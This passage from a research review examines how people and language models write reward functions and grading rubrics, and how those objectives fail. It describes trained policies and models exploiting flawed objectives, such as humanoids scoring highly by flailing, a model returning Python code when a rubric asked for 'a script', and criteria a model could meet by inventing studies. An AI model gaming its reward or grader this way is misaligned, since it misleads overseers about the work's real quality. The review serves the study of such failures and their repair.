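A designer usually looks for one reward function that works in every test environment, but a change that fixes the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues avoid this by having the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then inferring a common reward from them.

Suppose a robot arm has to keep clear of a vase. Any vase penalty from 2 to 10 leads to the right path in one room, and any penalty from 6 to 30 does in another. A designer writes 3 for the first room and 20 for the second, but neither number works in both. The algorithm treats the 3 as evidence for the whole range from 2 to 10, because every penalty in that range leads to the same path, and likewise treats the 20 as evidence for the range from 6 to 30. Together they point to a penalty between 6 and 10, which works in both rooms.

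Ratner and colleagues tested this on 30 online workers who set reward weights for a grid world, and another 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each person used both methods, adjusting the weights with sliders. The researchers measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in environments the participants hadn't worked on. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also found it easier.

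Some of that benefit might have come from the inference alone. To check, the researchers applied the same inference to the rewards participants had written for all the environments at once. In the grid world this reduced regret, but separate rewards for each environment still did significantly better.

Three further experiments, with 80 people each, tested the limits of the method. The average gains were smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every environment contained all five, it did about as well as writing a single reward, presumably because each part of the problem was then as hard as the whole. The reduction in time was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

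Participants always saw the path the true reward produces and had to find weights that reproduced it. The researchers had also chosen the features in advance. As in most of the logic studies, people only had to translate a known intention, so the results don't show whether the method helps someone who is still working out what they want.

### Finding the situation where a reward fails

Someone still has to choose the environments, and in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have a program do it. The program tracks which reward functions are consistent with everything the designer has written so far, and picks the environment where the designer's next revision should narrow them down most. This is usually one where those reward functions lead to different behaviour. The designer watches what the robot does there and revises the reward.

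The researchers tested the program on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. They compared the environments it chose with random ones and with "difficult" ones, where other cars and traffic cones were close by. With simulated designers, the program's environments led to significantly lower regret. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards for the same task. In new environments, the rewards they had designed using the program's environments led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. This is encouraging, but 14 colleagues are a small and possibly sympathetic sample.

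Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. In others, it narrowly missed a vehicle without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked these environments.

Designers tend to test cases they expect to work, while this program looks for cases where the reward may be wrong. It would probably have shown P23 a layout with the food and water in opposite corners. But it has to compute the best behaviour for many reward functions in many environments, which is practical for a simple driving simulator but not when each behaviour takes hours to train. It also can't find failures in environments outside its collection. *CRED* (2026) designs environments for a related purpose, to make people's choices between trajectories more informative.

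### A robot that asks about one feature

A robot can report which part of the reward is uncertain instead of showing the designer where the reward fails. In the study by Merker and colleagues, the robot that learned to carry a mug did this before requesting more demonstrations.

The method finds the uncertain feature by comparing the demonstrations it already has. If the mug is upright in all of them but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it. Both explanations fit, so the robot names the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

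The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, and a further analysis suggests why. The learning algorithm assumed that, in the new demonstrations, people had paid more attention to the named feature than to the others. Without this assumption, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, about as much as unguided demonstrations did. When the researchers applied the assumption to every group of demonstrations, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from telling the algorithm which part of a demonstration to rely on.

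Nearly all the people who got the message reported emphasising the feature it named, whereas people who had watched the robot's current behaviour often picked the wrong one. The message didn't significantly reduce their workload, though. Five of the 12 participants preferred the message, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

### Judging behaviour instead of writing numbers

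People can avoid writing a reward altogether by judging trajectories and letting an algorithm fit a reward to their judgements. With comparisons, the person picks the better of two trajectories. The usual model predicts that they will prefer A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the return under the learned reward. If the returns are 3 and 1, the prediction is 88%. Training adjusts the reward until the predictions match the person's choices. A comparison can't express that both trajectories are bad, however, or how much better one is than the other.

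With ratings, the person scores one trajectory at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly takes one trajectory from each rating level and ranks them by their returns under the learned reward. Training reduces the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings. If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

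Ratings are also quick to give. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. Each rating also helps order many pairs. Sorting 100 trajectories evenly into five levels orders 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. But misjudging one trajectory and putting it a level too low creates a false order in 19 pairs and removes a true one from 20.

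These methods remove several writing errors because the person doesn't have to choose the sign or size of a weight, or work out how rewards add up over a run. But people also make errors when they judge behaviours. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, experts contradicted the true reward in 12.8% of their choices when they saw two behaviours at a time, and in 10.8% when they could explore groups of behaviours.

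If raters' errors are independent, taking the majority of three judgements would reduce an error rate of 12.8% to 4.5%. This doesn't help when all the raters make the same error, for instance because the video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, or because they share a false belief about the environment.

It can be hard to tell an error from a preference. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate robot trajectories in one or two simulated tasks each, with 100 trajectories per task. Participants chose how many rating levels to use, from 4 to 12, and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the benchmark's reward. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people value things the benchmark doesn't measure, but inconsistent judging would produce the same pattern. Agents trained on these ratings still did nearly as well as agents trained on error-free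 simulated ratings, and participants found the work easy, rating their workload at about 2 out of 7.

Someone also has to choose which trajectories people judge. If none of the boat's recordings shows much circling, nobody can object to it. A wrong sign is also harder to notice because the learned reward is often a neural network, which people can't read the way they can read a list of eight weights.

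### Language models that write the reward code

A language model can write a reward function that people can read, and it can revise that function many times. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for this. They gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, then repeated these steps five times:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains an agent on each one that runs.
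3. It measures each agent with a task score that comes with the benchmark, such as how often the agent succeeds, and keeps the best reward function.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward function with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The resulting rewards did at least as well as the benchmark designers' own on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%). Removing the summary of the terms lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers tested this.

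The human-written rewards had an advantage in the comparison because the training settings had been tuned for them. Eureka also had an advantage, because it could try 80 reward functions in each search and chose among them using the same score later used for the comparison.

Eureka automates the trial and error that most practitioners use. But it needs the task score from the start, so somebody must already have written down the goal. The language model only searches for a reward that is easier to learn from. In Hungry Thirsty, this would be like giving the model [0, 0, 1, 1] and asking for a shaped version.

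*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes several later systems that rely less on a given score. REvolve can rank agents by people's preferences between videos. RDA uses a model that can interpret images to rate how well the agent completed the task. CARD reduces training by first checking whether a new reward ranks successful trajectories above failed ones, much as the trajectory alignment coefficient does.

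The same paper introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such systems under equal conditions. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and most searches trained 40 agents. Of the six published methods, REvolve did best overall, while the others were hard to tell apart. The four design choices, out of 30, that clearly helped were:

- keeping the version of each agent that earned the highest return under its own reward during training
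- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of the conversation.

Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second. The second used Claude's ratings of the agents' behaviour instead of benchmark scores.

The language model seems to avoid the crudest human errors. During development, the researchers checked whether each new reward function scored an expert's run higher than random behaviour, and all of the about 600 functions they checked passed. By contrast, one Lunar Lander participant rewarded the lander for crashing, and others rewarded it for moving away from the pad. However, the check is lenient, and the model may have seen these public benchmarks in its training data.

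### High scores for flailing

The quality of a search of this kind is limited by the score that guides it. The nine high-scoring humanoid policies, out of 67, that raters judged unnatural came from such searches, and some of the humanoids moved forward by flailing their limbs. The raters, two of BIRD's authors, watched 257 video clips without knowing which method produced each. Their ratings of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark's own scores for the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World (0.78) but weakly for the humanoids of HumanoidBench (0.26).

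The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. They agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less about whether it had moved naturally (0.54). For the humanoids, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible score, so other people would probably agree about those clips. The study is weaker evidence about how often the problem occurs in other tasks.

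In these nine cases, the error was in the benchmark's reward, which people had written. The language model never saw the reward's code, but most of the methods used that reward to choose the winner on HumanoidBench, so the search could exploit the error as effectively as a single agent could.

Replacing the score with a model's judgement can introduce errors in rating the best policies. Claude's ratings of low-scoring policies were about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters' were, but its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the human raters' error. Accuracy matters most for high-scoring policies because the search has to choose among its best candidates.

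### What the person still has to supply

Ma and colleagues also tried starting Eureka from a human-written reward. On every task tested, the result was better than both the original human reward and the reward Eureka found alone. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. The Hungry Thirsty results fit this, since the experts knew that hunger and thirst mattered but chose the wrong numbers. However, the business students missed half of their own aims, and all ten driving rewards in the closer audit left out an outcome that matters. A language model that starts from a person's list may improve the formula without adding what the person left out.

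People often notice an omission only when they see the behaviour. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person watched a simulated humanoid learn to run and wrote comments for GPT-4, in place of the automatic feedback. Twenty people then compared videos of this humanoid and one trained on Eureka's original reward. The humanoid trained with the person's comments ran slightly slower, but its gait was safer and more stable. A large majority preferred it, so the task score had apparently left out something people cared about.

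The BIRD researchers had similar problems with their own materials. Some task descriptions were inaccurate, and some camera angles hid whether a robot had succeeded. The model rated those clips anyway, and the researchers discovered the problem when they watched the videos themselves.

Automation can therefore do much of the work of choosing weights, fixing code and retraining agents. A person still has to describe the task, choose the score or the judge, and decide which situations count. Some of the time saved on weights would be well spent trying to exploit the score, as the BIRD researchers did when they wrote humanoid policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place.

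## What reduces errors in objectives for language model fine-tuning?

Training the writer is the best-tested way to reduce errors in prompts. In a randomised experiment, 40 minutes of practice in stating requirements reduced the number of requirements novices omitted from 5.6 to 3.2 per person. For rubrics, researchers have mostly measured whether a model trained on a repaired rubric gives better answers, rather than counting errors in the rubric. Several repairs help by that measure. But language models wrote most of those rubrics and made the repairs, so the experiments don't show whether the same methods would help human authors make fewer errors.

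### Practice in stating requirements

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma and colleagues tested participants before and after training. In each test, participants saw a working application, such as a noughts-and-crosses game or a travel adviser, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. The researchers had a list of the requirements behind each application, so they could count what a prompt left out or got wrong. The overall score averages the share of requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the share of features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

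The group that practised stating requirements worked on a version of Tetris and an email proofreader. If a learner forgot to mention the title, a tutor program asked what was on top of the board. If a learner described the pieces' movement vaguely, the program could show a game in which the pieces also moved upwards. The comparison group watched a 20-minute video on prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

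The requirements group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the comparison group's barely changed. Wrong requirements became slightly more common in the requirements group (from 0.5 to 0.7 per person), so the group improved by leaving out fewer requirements. Prompts with more omissions led to worse output (a correlation of −0.49), while wrong requirements made almost no difference. A popular tool for rewriting prompts added an average of only half a missing requirement per person, and it never added an unusual one such as crossing out the winning squares.

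The requirements group spent longer on the final test (19 minutes compared with 14), which may explain some of the difference. Even after training, its average score was below 50%. The tutor also relied on a complete list of requirements, and participants had a finished application to copy, but someone writing a new rubric has neither.

### Approving and rejecting tests

When a coding model trains on tests, the tests are the objective. People may find it easier to judge a test than to write one, and Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder on that idea. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. The tool then asks the user about the test that divides the candidates most evenly, using the score

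(smaller of the passing and failing groups) / (larger of the two).

With five candidate programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, and a test that one passes and four fail scores 1/4. The tool shows the user the first test, because either accepting or rejecting it eliminates at least two programs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. The request doesn't specify whether to keep duplicates, but the user can settle this by rejecting one test.

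Fifteen programmers each used three versions of an assistant, one per task, to find the correct program among five suggestions. With no tests, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they approved or rejected two tests first, they succeeded 84% of the time. Correct answers about the tests left only three or four programs to choose from, which explains some of the gain, but this would raise the success rate of a random guess only from 20% to between 25% and 33%. Participants also reported a lower workload with the tests (28 out of 100, compared with 45) and took about the same time.

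When participants had to supply the correct output themselves, the success rate was 64%, not significantly better than with no tests. One task asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply it wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. One wrong reply eliminates every correct program, whereas PICK, a similar tool for logical formulas, normally requires a second judgement before eliminating a formula.

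In a larger evaluation, the method raised the accuracy of generated code by about 46 percentage points within five questions. A reference solution answered the questions, so the figure is for a user who never makes a mistake. Approved tests could go into a verifier, but the researchers didn't train a model on them.

### Feedback on a person's own rubric

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, ran a controlled experiment in which 36 people wrote rubrics. Their tool scores a draft against a "rubric of rubrics" based on published advice, explains the score and suggests changes. A language model judge rated its users' rubrics higher than those written with simpler systems, and the users found the tool more helpful and closer to their own judgement.

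These rubrics were for giving feedback on writing, and nobody trained a model on them. A rubric can follow all the published advice about clear criteria and still reward the wrong thing, so the result is encouraging about the rubrics' form but is little evidence of their value as objectives.

### Repairing a rubric during training

In the remaining experiments, researchers changed the rubric and then graded the trained model. One fix is to write new criteria based on the difference between a good answer and a better one. This follows the argument in *Chasing the Tail* that a rubric needs to be most accurate among the best answers.

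Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply this repair throughout training and add a second one that closes loopholes. GPT-4.1 first writes a reference answer to each prompt. At every training step, a judge model compares the reference with the highest-scoring answer from the model being trained. If that answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. If not, the judge picks the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a sharper criterion.

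For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the rubric required "a script", and the model returned Python code. The judge added a criterion that the script must be a broadcast, not a program. Breaking such a prohibition reduces the whole reward to zero. Otherwise, an answer that met ten ordinary criteria and broke one prohibition would still score 10/11, or 0.91.

Li and colleagues tested each repair separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers its answers to another model's, and InfoBench measures how well it follows instructions:

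| Rubric used in training | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Criteria from contrasts only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Loophole repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Loophole repairs only, without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Both repairs (CARE) | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Contrasts produced most of the gain on Arena-Hard, but with contrasts alone, the model's win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 200 and then fell. With both repairs, it kept rising and reached 47% at step 300, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. Three repeat runs each reached 45%. Against a model that had no part in the training, the win rate rose from 16% to 69%. Each training step took 41% longer than with a fixed rubric.

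The loophole repairs seem to be reliable because of the reference answers. Human annotators accepted 199 of 200 reference answers. They also checked 200 of the judge's decisions about exploitation, and agreed with 99.1% of them when the judge had a reference answer but only 67.1% when it didn't. Repairs made without the reference answers led to a lower InfoBench score than the fixed rubric did, so a bad repair can be worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

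New criteria can have loopholes of their own. In one case, the judge replaced a request for "specific studies" on music and plant growth with a demand for at least two named studies, which a model could meet by inventing two. The judge model also decides how the criteria should be corrected without input from the person who wanted the system, whereas in EvalGen a developer decides.

### Criteria that have to hold together

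Mahmoud and colleagues linked the decline in their medical answers to rubrics that mostly reward mentioning things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that adding up points across criteria is also a cause, because a model can offset missing crucial advice with easy extras. Its remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort a checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes an answer fail the group outright. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets the whole description.

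Suppose a rubric for chest pain has ten equally weighted criteria: three about getting urgent help, three about possible causes and four about what to do while waiting. A rambling answer meets two, two and three of them, and a focused answer meets three, one and one. Scoring each criterion separately gives the rambling answer 0.7 and the focused answer 0.5. If a group earns points only when all its criteria are met, the scores become 0 and 0.3. The group scores are still added together, though, so an answer that meets every criterion about causes and waiting but never mentions an ambulance scores 0.7.

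The experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each particular question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, also written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
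| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same wording, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same wording, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Tripling the weight of critical criteria and dropping duplicate and formatting criteria didn't help, so a writer who has set the weights badly may gain little from adjusting them. The simplest repair was to give the judge the unchanged checklist and ask for one overall rating. This did as well as ProRubric, though in science it recovered much less of the loss. The same variant did best overall for Gunjal and colleagues.

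None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Ordinary fine-tuning on selected example answers did, reaching 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered the score on a science test by 5 points. ProRubric's gain also depends on the judge, and was 10.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6.1 with another model. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

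The same work includes a check that someone writing an objective could run before any training. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. When the reward was the sum of the criteria, naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Like the driving auditors' comparison of a crash with a parked car, this check exposes a fault in the objective with little effort.

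### Drafts tested on strong and weak answers

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft five rubrics and test every criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one. A criterion's edge is the share of the strong model's answers that meet it minus the share of the weak model's answers that do. If four of five strong-model answers and one of three weak-model answers meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds missing criteria, and then removes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could meet. A criterion that rewards a habit merely more common in strong models, such as writing at length, would also have a positive edge.

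To find criteria missing from a rubric, a model writes deliberately bad answers whose defects the rubric might overlook, and a reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric lists those defects. This was the most useful single step, raising the average rank correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. Two full rounds of refinement raised it to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best earlier method. The step resembles a premortem, but the benefit here was measured for a language model.

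A model with 9 billion parameters was then trained on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and graded on 500 others, using the physicians' criteria. It scored 0.0315 higher (95% interval 0.021 to 0.043) than the same model trained on rubrics from the best earlier method, a relative gain of 4.5%. These figures imply scores of about 0.73 and 0.70, up from 0.61 before training, so the earlier method already provided about three quarters of the improvement. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers in both training and testing, but the advantage remained when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 regraded them.

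Expert-written criteria make this a stronger test than most. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage of HealthBench's criteria rose while appropriateness fell by half, so a higher score doesn't rule out the same decline here. The evidence in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) has a similar weakness. Its training method did better on medical benchmarks than ordinary rubric training when the researchers removed half the criteria or made them ambiguous. But when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested that method, appropriateness fell as far as with ordinary training.

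### When similar models write the rubric and judge the answers

If similar models write the rubric, grade the training answers and evaluate the result, all three stages can miss the same errors. The score would then improve even if people thought the answers were worse. In the ProRubric experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the grouped descriptions and judged the trained models. When another model wrote the descriptions, appropriateness changed by less than two points, so a bias towards DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own wording probably doesn't explain the results. The comparison doesn't rule out errors that both models make.

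*RubricBench* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that model-written rubrics have faults. Human judges used a rubric to choose the better of two answers. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54% with the same change of rubrics. Since careful people also did badly with Gemini's rubrics, a better judge wouldn't have solved the problem. The benchmark consists of deliberately difficult examples, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary ones.

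Experts who only read generated rubrics have judged them much more favorably. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for 60 agent tasks at 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, which was 0.2 to 0.4 below expert-designed ones. The generated rubrics mainly missed unusual cases, such as a website asking the agent to prove that it is human. The two studies used different tasks and generators, but together they suggest that experts can rate a rubric highly even if it works badly. *RubricRAG* (2026) also finds that generated medical rubrics lack the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones, and that showing the generator human-written rubrics for similar questions reduces this gap.

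Many papers answer the objection by comparing their judge with people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where the average physician scored 0.65. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 with experts on 940 criteria. Such checks show whether a judge applies a criterion as a person would, but not whether the criterion belongs in the rubric. Agreement also depends on how open the question is. In *QUBRIC* (2026), which rewrites questions together with their rubrics, disagreement between graders rose from 12.1% on the most closed quarter of questions to 17.6% on the most open quarter.

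Questions with known answers partly solve this problem. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) had a model study wrong solutions alongside correct ones and list about 250 typical errors for each subject. A judge then marked a new solution wrong if it contained any error on the list. Training with this judge improved accuracy by up to 45% over training with a general one, and came close to the results of checking every answer while needing as few as a fifth of the known answers. Because the final test is whether answers are correct, a shared preference for a certain style can't inflate the result much. The method doesn't extend to questions without a correct answer, which are the main reason for using rubrics.

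For those questions, human review remains the obvious safeguard. In *RUBAS* (2026), people revised the rubrics for 200 tasks that train agents to act safely, and the revised rubrics were generally stricter than those from three leading models. This suggests that the reviewers mostly tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, and expect this to be much faster than writing them from scratch. None of these studies measured how many faults a reviewer finds. Spreadsheet inspectors often missed errors, so one review of a generated rubric may not be enough.
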